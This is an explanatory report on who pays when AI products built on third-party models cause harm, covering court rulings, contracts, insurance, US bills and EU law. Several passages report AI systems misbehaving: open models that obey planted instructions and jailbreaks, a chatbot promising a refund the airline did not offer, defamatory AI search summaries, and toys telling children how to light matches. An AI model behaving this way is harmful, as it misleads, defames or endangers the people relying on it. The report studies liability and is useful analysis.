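Open-weight models have become good enough for most products of the kind described here. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long they took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A deployer could therefore download a model roughly as good as the best closed model at the start of September, or in early June if it wanted an American one. Mozilla instead measured the length of the tasks that models can complete, and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months.

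Models at this level usually need data-centre hardware, so a model that fits inside a toy or a dashboard will be much further behind. These estimates measure ability, which is a poor guide to security. In PromptArmor's test of office agents, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro followed planted instructions far more often than Claude Fable 5.2.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a similar gap in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025). Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center is part of a government that wants American companies to win this market, and newer models have since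 replaced the ones it tested. The American group also included an open-weight model from OpenAI, so the comparison is not simply between open and closed models.

A deployer that runs a Chinese model's weights on its own machines does not send its prompts to the lab that made the model, which avoids the leaks that Dragos found. But the downloaded model still has any vulnerability to jailbreaks and planted instructions it had when the lab released it, and the deployer's wrapper has to make up for that.

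## Court rulings, contracts and US bills on who pays for harm

Someone harmed when a wrapper fails will usually sue the company whose name is on the product. That company then has to find out whether the model maker will pay any of the cost. Three well-known rulings, from Canada, Germany and the United States, deal with harm from chatbots and AI summaries, but none settles how a deployer and an unrelated model maker should divide the cost. For now, the division depends mostly on their contracts, which usually favour the model maker.

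### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page that stated the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay.

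In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the dispute as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed customers a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

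The decision does not bind courts because, as Business Law Today points out, it came from a tribunal. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada's chatbot may also have been pre-programmed, since Moffatt used it about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers had no occasion to consider whether a supplier shared the blame.

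The decision mentions no evidence that Air Canada had tested its chatbot. A shop that had tested its assistant on refund questions and blocked unauthorised promises could answer a negligence claim by arguing that it took reasonable care, even if one bad answer got through. It might still lose, because Rivers did not explain how much care would have been enough.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

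In January 2026, when people typed the name of a Munich publisher into Google's search box, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, a language-model summary that appears above the ordinary search results. The overview began with "Yes", accused the publisher of dubious business practices and subscription traps, and falsely linked it to other companies. One source the overview cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

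On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order was an interim injunction (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*), so the court did not award damages.

The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, not as a search result, because the overview restated the material in new words and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It held Google responsible because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence its algorithms. Google argued that readers could check the links. The judges answered that a speaker normally remains responsible for a false statement even if listeners could have checked it, and that a summary everyone had to verify would not be very useful. They also worried that the publisher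 would be left unprotected, since it could not sue the linked websites for claims they had never made.

Under German law, the publisher did not have to prove fault to get this order. The court did not decide whether a company must check its AI's statements before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources. A deployer in Germany therefore needs a working complaints address and someone to compare disputed answers with their sources. Changing the answer may not be enough to end a case. Google's overviews had already changed, but the court still saw a risk of repetition because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty.

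Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The court reasoned that users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites, and that the search company only provides the technical framework. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and the Munich one reputation, so both results could stand, but the courts disagree about whose statement an AI summary is. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

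Google made the model and ran the product, so the court did not have to separate those roles. Its reasoning only partly fits a company that rents a model, which also offers the AI to its users but cannot influence the model's training. Such a company would probably still face an injunction, because the same German rules cover people who contribute indirectly to a harm they had the legal power to prevent, and a deployer can filter a false statement or switch the assistant off.

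### Google as a possible component supplier in Florida

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on the app, and she alleged that its design caused his death. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided which claims could go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A judge assumes at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway made no finding that either company caused the death.

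Character Technologies had its own model and ran its own app. Google's position was closer to that of a separate model maker, though not a typical one. The startup's founders had developed the conversational model LaMDA at Google, and Garcia alleged that Character's model began there too. In August 2024, Character announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its model and rehired the founders. Google told Law360 that the companies were "entirely separate" and that it had made no component of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

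Under Florida law, the supplier of a component can be liable for a finished product in either of two situations:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough. Garcia claimed that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had provided cloud services and specialised chips without which the product would not have existed. Google would not have supplied a component if Character had merely used technology similar to what Google had already made public. Conway contrasted Google's alleged role with an earlier case in which designing car seats together with the carmaker did not amount to substantial participation.

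She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge and substantial help. As evidence of knowledge, Garcia pointed to research by Google employees on the dangers of the company's conversational models. Garcia argued that Google's help went beyond routine business services because it had tailored its services to Character's needs.

A model maker that sells the same hosted model to every customer seems less likely to be held liable under these tests than Google did. It could argue that the model works as intended for adults and that the toymaker alone decided to put it in a toy bear. A model maker that helps a carmaker adapt a model to one vehicle participates more in the integration, although the car-seat case suggests that joint design may not be enough to make it liable. A model maker would also find it harder to deny knowing about harm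 if it kept serving a toy after a detailed report, instead of suspending the account as OpenAI did with FoloToy.

Character and Google had argued that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech. Conway was not prepared to accept this so early in the case. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. According to Law360, she dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

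Google and Character agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on terms they did not disclose, so no jury will decide whether Google supplied a defective component. In October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character had gone bankrupt. A family that can sue only a deployer with no money may recover very little even if it wins.

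| Ruling | Deployer | Model maker | Separate companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Air Canada | Unknown | Unknown |
| Munich | Google | Google | No |
| Garcia | Character Technologies | Character Technologies, allegedly building on Google's work | Partly |

### What model makers' contracts provide

Most deployers accept a model maker's standard terms, such as OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, when they open an account. Usually only large customers can negotiate. Makers often revise these terms, so a deployer needs to read the version it agreed to.

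| Subject | OpenAI's terms of November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Safety duties | The customer had to follow OpenAI's policies and judge whether answers were accurate and suitable for its purpose |
| Warranties | OpenAI did not promise that the service would be free of errors |
| Indemnities | OpenAI covered claims that its service infringed intellectual property, and the customer covered claims about its own application |
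| Cap on damages | The fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions that included the indemnities |

An indemnity is a promise to pay for someone else's legal losses. The two in the table cover very different risks. OpenAI's would help a toymaker if a novelist sued over copied text, but not if a toy gave a child dangerous advice, which the toymaker is more likely to worry about.

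Suppose a toymaker pays $40,000 a year for a model on these terms, and a court orders it to pay an injured family $2 million. Even if the toymaker proved that the model maker had broken the contract, it would normally recover no more than $40,000. If the family sued the model maker instead, the model maker could use the indemnity to demand the money from the toymaker, and the cap would not apply. The toymaker could therefore pay for a fault in the model that it could not repair.

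The terms for open-weight models offer even less. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many of them, disclaims warranties and liability as far as the law allows. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models does the same and also requires the user to indemnify Meta against other people's claims.

Outsiders not bound by these contracts, such as a child who is hurt or a publisher whose reputation suffers, can still sue the model maker. The deployer's indemnity only decides who pays afterwards, and it is worth nothing to the model maker if the deployer is bankrupt.

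A carmaker or another large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, and the most valuable would be a higher cap for injuries. It could also ask for notice before the model changes and for help with investigations, since a company in Tesla's position may need the model maker's records to learn what its assistant said.

### What insurers exclude

An American company normally expects its general liability insurance to pay if a product injures someone. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower one applies only to defamation and similar harms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including professional liability.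 It applies to almost any use of AI.

Insurers choose whether to add these clauses, so deployers need to read their policies at each renewal. Under the broadest exclusion, a toymaker's insurance might pay if a child choked on a talking bear's plastic eye, but not if the bear's replies persuaded the child to do something dangerous.

Some insurers sell separate cover for AI. Since 2025, a startup called Armilla has offered policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the outset. A deployer would presumably need good records of its original tests to make a claim. The cover would suit a company whose assistant deteriorates after a model update, but would be much less useful when the fault was there from the start, as with a toymaker whose bear gave explicit answers from the first day.

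### California's rule against blaming the AI

Air Canada's argument would also fail in California. AB 316, a state law in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from claiming in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to both model makers and deployers.

Under the law, a deployer can still argue that its product did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. If a planted instruction made an AI sales agent leak customer data, for example, the company could blame the attacker, or a model maker that had ignored a known weakness. The law does not specify how to divide the damages among them.

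### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

Some US proposals would put more of the liability on AI developers. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue developers under federal product liability rules. Deployers would take on a developer's liability mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it.

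The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, published in July 2026, covers the chain of companies in more detail. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote it as a template for state legislatures, so it has no legal force unless a state adopts it.

The bill would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, even if customers only reach the model over the internet. An injured person would first have to show that the model was defective under the state's existing law. Courts would also consider the developer's testing before release, its warnings, its safeguards against jailbreaking and prompt injection, and whether people could realistically intervene while the model was running. Following the industry's best current practice would not by itself be a defence.

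If a defective model caused the harm, each developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a direct enough cause would be jointly and severally liable. This normally means that the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards a family $1 million and assigns 60% of the responsibility to the model maker and 40% to the toymaker. If the toymaker is bankrupt, the family can collect everything from the model maker. If the toymaker pays everything, it can claim $600,000 back. The bill would also void contracts that require others to indemnify the developer, so the model maker could not use one to return that $600,000 to the toymaker. (The bill makes companies liable "to the extent" that their conduct caused the harm, and a court might read those words as limiting each company to its own share.)

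A developer could avoid being treated as the manufacturer by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. The alteration would have to change the model's behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Ordinary fine-tuning, prompt writing and supplying the model with documents would not count as substantial alterations. A deployer that cannot retrain its model would therefore almost never become the model's manufacturer. The deployer would still be responsible for its toy or car under ordinary law, including for faults unrelated to the model.

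The definitions are broader than the word "frontier" suggests. A model qualifies if it can do tasks in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption if it ran without meaningful human control. A developer is anyone who has used more than a set amount of computing power in training, or who "develops, maintains, or controls" such a model, so a company below the computing threshold can still count as a developer. A toymaker that runs downloaded weights on its own servers arguably maintains and controls the model, and could be treated as a manufacturer. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they define deployers separately, but a legislature would need to fix the wording.

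The institute supports the bill because it considers developers better able than deployers to prevent harm. It argues that only developers have access to the training data, test results and design choices that determine whether a model is reasonably safe, and that developers' contracts shift liability to deployers with "limited ability to test, safeguard, or avoid" harms from the underlying model.

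Deployers can do more around the model than this argument suggests, although a toymaker cannot remove a backdoor or make the model better at resisting planted instructions. FoloToy's bear improved greatly within a year, probably without retraining, and a carmaker can stop its doors from unlocking at speed whatever command the model outputs. Deployers can also test the finished product. The better argument for joint liability is that each company controls different safeguards and an injured family cannot tell which one failed. The bill partly accounts for these differences in control, since courts would divide responsibility partly by each company's contribution to the defect and its access to information about the model's risks.

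### Objections to strict liability

Strict liability makes a person or company responsible for harm even without carelessness or bad intent. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injuries the tiger causes, whatever precautions the owner took. The institute's bill is milder because the injured person must prove that the model was defective. Kahn lists three objections to strict liability for AI companies: it might not work, it could curtail open-source development, and it could push the companies into their customers' markets.

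It might not work if people can rarely prove what caused their injuries. A family would need a record of what the toy said, which may exist only on a server belonging to the toymaker or the model maker. The bill would help a little by requiring developers to keep test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years and allowing courts to hold missing records against them.

The objection about open models is stronger. The maker of a hosted model can cut off a careless customer and raise its prices to cover damages. The maker of an open-weight model often earns nothing from a download and cannot take it back. Under the bill, it would also lose the exception for substantial alteration if it should have known that releasing the weights would make the alteration possible. A cautious company might stop releasing weights, leaving deployers with fewer models to run themselves. Supporters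 could reply that a company should pay if its release foreseeably injures people. How much the rule would discourage releases depends largely on how readily courts would find an ordinary open-weight model defective.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American family might struggle to collect damages from a company in Beijing. If a toymaker had used such a model and was partly to blame for the harm, joint liability could make the toymaker pay all the damages. Deployers would then have a reason to prefer a supplier with American assets, even if a Chinese model were safer.

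A company that must pay for accidents in other firms' products may also prefer to make the products itself, or to supply only a few large customers with good insurance. Small toymakers could then lose access to the best models. Some selection would be welcome, because liability would give model makers a reason to vet toymakers, which most of the model makers PIRG examined had not done. But refusing customers could also reduce competition if a model maker did it because it wanted their market.

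Liability may also discourage companies from looking for dangers or reporting them, because a lawyer can use a frank test report as evidence. This is less of a problem under pure strict liability, where a company's knowledge makes no difference, than under rules that depend on what the company knew. The bill mixes the two, since a failure to warn depends on what the company knew or should have known. To counter the problem, the bill counts poor testing and poor documentation against the developer. That would make silence riskier, but developers might respond with warnings too long and general for a toymaker to use.

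### How rules for deployers alone can reduce safety

Legislatures can also set minimum safety standards in advance, and they have to decide which companies must meet them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how a weak standard could make products less safe if it covers only the company selling a product such as a toy or car, and not the developer of the general-purpose model inside it.

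Their game has a model maker, a deployer and a regulator, who move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the model maker, the deployer or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the product's revenue.
3. The model maker decides how much to spend on safety.
4. The deployer decides how much safety to add, and the product goes on sale.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. Let a be the safety of the model and b the safety of the finished product. Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which the revenue is b, the model maker spends a² and the deployer spends (b − a)². The squares mean that each further improvement is more expensive than the last. If the companies split the revenue equally, their profits are:

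- Model maker: b/2 − a²
- Deployer: b/2 − (b − a)²

Without any rule, the model maker and the deployer each contribute 0.25 to the product's safety level, because beyond that point more safety would add more to each company's costs than to its share of the revenue. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer to bring safety to at least 0.49, just below the product's existing level of 0.5. The model maker can stop spending on safety, because the law makes the deployer provide whatever is missing. Reaching 0.49 on its own costs the deployer 0.49², or 0.2401, and its share of the revenue is 0.245. That leaves a tiny profit, so the deployer stays in business and does the minimum. The model maker now earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875, and safety has fallen from 0.5 to 0.49.

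That fall is small, but a weaker rule can do more damage. The same formulas give these results for other minimum levels:

| Rule | Model's safety | Product's safety | Model maker's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer at least 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Deployer at least 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer at least 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
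| Model maker at least 0.50, deployer at least 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the deployer makes the product less safe. Below 0.375, the model maker would lose more revenue than it saved by cutting its safety work, so nothing changes. Above 0.5, safety improves, but the model maker does only enough safety work to keep the deployer in business, which leaves the deployer with no profit.

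The last row shows why a rule for both companies can work better. The companies share the extra revenue from safety improvements, so each benefits when the other improves safety, but neither can trust the other to spend more on safety than is in its own interest. A rule that binds both removes the need for that trust, so safety doubles and both companies earn more than without regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum below the unregulated level will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, whatever the exact numbers. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. The range of minimums that backfire is wider when the model maker takes a larger share, which is worrying for a small toymaker that has to accept a large company's prices.

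Laufer and colleagues also study a version in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. In an example with one model maker and three deployers, a rule for the deployers alone reduced safety in two of the three products. A rule that also covered the model maker avoided this.

Safety may be much more expensive for a deployer that cannot retrain a model than for the model's maker, but setting a minimum for the deployer can still make the product less safe. If the deployer's costs in the worked example are ten times as high, the product has a safety level of 0.275 without regulation. With a minimum of 0.2 for the deployer, the model maker cuts its own contribution from 0.25 to 0.1, and the product's safety level falls to 0.2.

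In the model, however, a deployer can always reach the required level if it spends enough. A real toymaker could spend heavily on filters and still not remove a hidden trigger from the language model's weights. The regulator in the game also sets fixed standards with strict penalties, whereas a court awards damages after someone is hurt, so the result supports joint liability only by analogy.

The assumption that customers pay more for safety matters most. A carmaker may well test a model carefully before buying it, so the model maker gains from doing safety work, which it could then cut back under regulation. Parents can hardly tell a safe talking bear from a dangerous one. If safety earns no extra revenue, the model maker in this game does no safety work even without regulation, so a rule for toymakers cannot make it do less.

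## The EU AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that make, sell or use AI, and authorities can fine companies that breach them. The new Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. Under both laws, a company that sells a product under its own name is responsible for the whole product, including a third-party model that it cannot change.

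### "Provider" and "deployer" under the AI Act

Under the Act, a "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use (springlex, *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*). A "provider" is a company that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 25*). A toymaker that builds a talking bear on a hosted model is therefore the provider of an AI system, while the model maker is the provider of a general-purpose model.

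| Product | Provider of the AI system | Deployer under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Talking bear in a family home | Toymaker | Nobody |
| The same bear in a nursery | Toymaker | The nursery |
| Assistant in a taxi company's cars | Carmaker | The taxi company |
| Shop's own assistant, built on a hosted model | The shop | The shop |
| Agentforce, used by a sales team | Salesforce | The subscriber |

The shop appears twice because a company that builds a system for its own use is also a provider. A Salesforce subscriber that puts an agent on its website under its own brand might also count as a provider.

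### What model makers must tell the companies that use their models

Article 53 requires the maker of a general-purpose model to supply documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include:

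- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the licence and the acceptable use policy
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to build the model into a product
- where relevant, the type and origin of the training data

The annex's list does not include safety test results. It entitles a toymaker to know the size of the context window, but does not clearly entitle it to know how often the model's safeguards fail after forty minutes of conversation. The toymaker could argue that such a weakness is one of the limitations the model maker has to explain. If the model maker refuses, the toymaker can complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model makers.

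These duties began on 2 August 2025, but makers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to GPT-4o, the default model in FoloToy's bear when PIRG tested it in 2025.

Makers of open-source models do not have to supply the documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model does not qualify as open-source if its licence restricts who may use it or for what purpose, even if it is free to download. Mistral would therefore probably have to document the model whose licence excludes large companies.

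### Fine-tuning and the one-third threshold

A company that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version and take on the same documentation duties as a model maker. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, so the one-third threshold is about 2.4 × 10²³. A toymaker that fine-tunes this model once on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each would use about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ calculations, or one two-millionth of the threshold.

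Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore far from enough to make a company the model's provider, and writing a system prompt or adding filters involves no training. The exception is a model whose maker has clearly excluded the EU market. If a company builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, even if it left the model itself unchanged. A toymaker should check the licence for such an exclusion before downloading a model.

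### When a company takes on the duties for a high-risk system

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs and technical documents, allow for human oversight, and meet standards for accuracy and cybersecurity. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products that an outside body must assess, or safety components of such products.

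Article 25 determines when these duties pass to another company. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

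For example, if an employer subscribed to a customer-support agent and instructed it to rank job applicants, the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model. The original provider would then have to hand over technical documents, disclose known failure modes and give the employer enough access to test the system. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Most providers will presumably add this to their terms.

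Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. This would strengthen a toymaker's position against a large model maker, whose standard terms offer little of this. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but makers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release the weights for free. It is hard to see how thousands of companies that download the same weights would each get a signed agreement from the model's maker.

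The July amendments added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. Both companies are required to have an agreement, so a small firm whose supplier refuses to sign could also be in breach.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

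| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, such as exploiting children's vulnerabilities to cause significant harm |
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for makers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system, and the Commission's power to fine model makers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" systems, and machine-readable marking of synthetic content from systems sold before August 2026 |
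| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use (previously August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products such as toys (previously August 2027) |

Products that reach the market before the high-risk rules begin are exempt from them until their design changes significantly. If a toymaker sells the first unit of a bear in July 2028, it can keep selling identical bears for years without meeting those rules. If the bear uses a hosted model, however, the toymaker has to replace the model when its maker retires it, and an authority could well regard the new model as a significant change, which would end the exemption. With an open-weight model, the toymaker could keep the same design for as long as it liked.

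### What the Product Liability Directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It treats software as a product whether the software runs on a device or reaches the user over the internet, so it can apply to both open-weight and hosted models. It also covers digital services that a product needs for one of its functions. Its examples include a voice assistant that controls other products.

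The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products placed on the market after that date, and the old law covered only those placed before it, so neither would have covered a product first sold on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May. EU product law normally considers when each unit is placed on the market, so a bear placed on the market in 2027 falls under the new rules even if its design is older.

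An injured person can claim against several companies:

- the manufacturer of the finished product, including for any defective component it built in
- the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective
- the importer or authorised representative, if a manufacturer is outside the EU, or failing both, the company that stores and ships the product
- a shop, or an online marketplace that appears to be the seller, if it does not identify one of these companies or its own supplier within a month

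If more than one company is liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The importer matters most for toys that ship from China, like FoloToy's.

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| Harm | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Burns after a toy explained how to light a match | Yes, if the toy was defective and caused them |
| A child's distress after a toy's sexual remarks | Only if doctors recognise it as psychological harm |
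| Damage to a car caused by its own assistant | No |
| Family photos that an AI agent deleted | Yes, unless the family can restore them free of charge |
| Customer records stolen through a sales agent | No |
| Money lost through wrong advice about a refund | No |
| A damaged reputation, as in the Munich ruling on Google | No |

Business software is therefore mostly outside the Directive. A company whose customer data leaks through Agentforce has to rely on its contract, and its customers have to rely on data protection law.

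### Proving that a product was defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider foreseeable use, including the predictable behaviour of children, and the needs of the product's intended users. Warnings cannot make a defective product safe. Labelling a talking bear for ages 16 to 18 would therefore do little to protect a company from liability if it advertises the bear for three-year-olds.

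The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes each step easier. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and to compile existing records into a new document. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

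Another presumption, especially important for AI, applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its role in the injury. The injured person then only has to show that the defect or its role is likely, without explaining how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

A company gains little by keeping no logs, because even though it has no logs to disclose, it also lacks the evidence to rebut a presumption against it. If the model maker holds the records, the company needs a contractual right to them, because the Directive does not harmonise the rules on getting evidence from companies outside the lawsuit.

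### Countries that are not ready

All 27 member states must turn the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, has the latest full count.

| Progress by late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| National law adopted | 3 (Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12 |
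| First steps taken | 7 |
| No known progress | 5 (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain) |

The German parliament passed its law in the week of 9 October, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had finished consulting on a draft but still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. In a country that is late, an injured person generally has to sue under the existing national law. Courts there must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they cannot apply the Directive directly against a private company.

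National laws will also differ, sometimes even where the Directive doesn't leave countries a choice. Covington (2025), another law firm, notes in an updated survey that the Dutch draft does not expressly require psychological harm to be medically recognised. That could make it easier to claim for harm caused by what a toy said to a child. Finland's draft omits the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, which Germany and several other countries keep. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption. It is unclear whether the Directive permits this wording.

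### A talking bear on a hosted model

Suppose a toymaker in Lithuania starts selling a talking bear for children aged five to eight in February 2027. The bear uses a hosted model from a large American company on its standard terms. In May, the bear tells a six-year-old how to light a match, much as some toys did in PIRG's tests. The child burns her hand and sets fire to the kitchen.

Under the AI Act, the toymaker is the provider of the bear's AI system and must make sure people know they are talking to AI unless this is obvious, which it may not be to a six-year-old. The Act's ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities also already applies. The European Parliament's guide to the Act gives voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children as an example of a banned system. One bad answer to a child's question would probably not fall under the ban, but repeatedly pressing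 children to do dangerous things might.

It is harder to say whether the bear would be high-risk from August 2028. Under the Omnibus, a system used solely for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The toymaker could argue that the chatbot is only entertainment, but an authority could answer that teaching children to light matches is a dangerous failure.

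The toymaker's guard model could itself make it easier to classify the toy as high-risk. The amended Act defines a safety function as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which is what a filter for dangerous answers does. Ordinary code that applies fixed rules, such as playing only approved lines, generally does not count as AI and would avoid this problem.

The bear would also have to require an outside assessment. Under the EU's current toy law, manufacturers can assess their own toys if they follow official standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, an outside body must do it. Those standards were written for hazards such as small parts and flammable fur, so a talking bear may well need an outside assessment. An assessment required only because the bear's Wi-Fi might cause radio interference would not count. A new toy regulation, which applies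 from August 2030, will also require manufacturers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health.

The family's claim for compensation does not depend on any of this. The Directive covers the child's burns and the damage to the kitchen, but not damage to the bear itself. The family would ask for the transcript and argue that nobody expects a toy for five-year-olds to explain how to light matches.

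The toymaker's most promising defence is that the bear only supplied information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice applied the old law to a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

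A court could distinguish the bear from the newspaper because a person wrote the newspaper's advice, whereas the bear's software generated its answer in reply to a child. The bear is also meant to talk safely with children. The Directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The family's argument seems stronger, but no court has decided the point, and the answer could determine whether the Directive helps much with talking toys.

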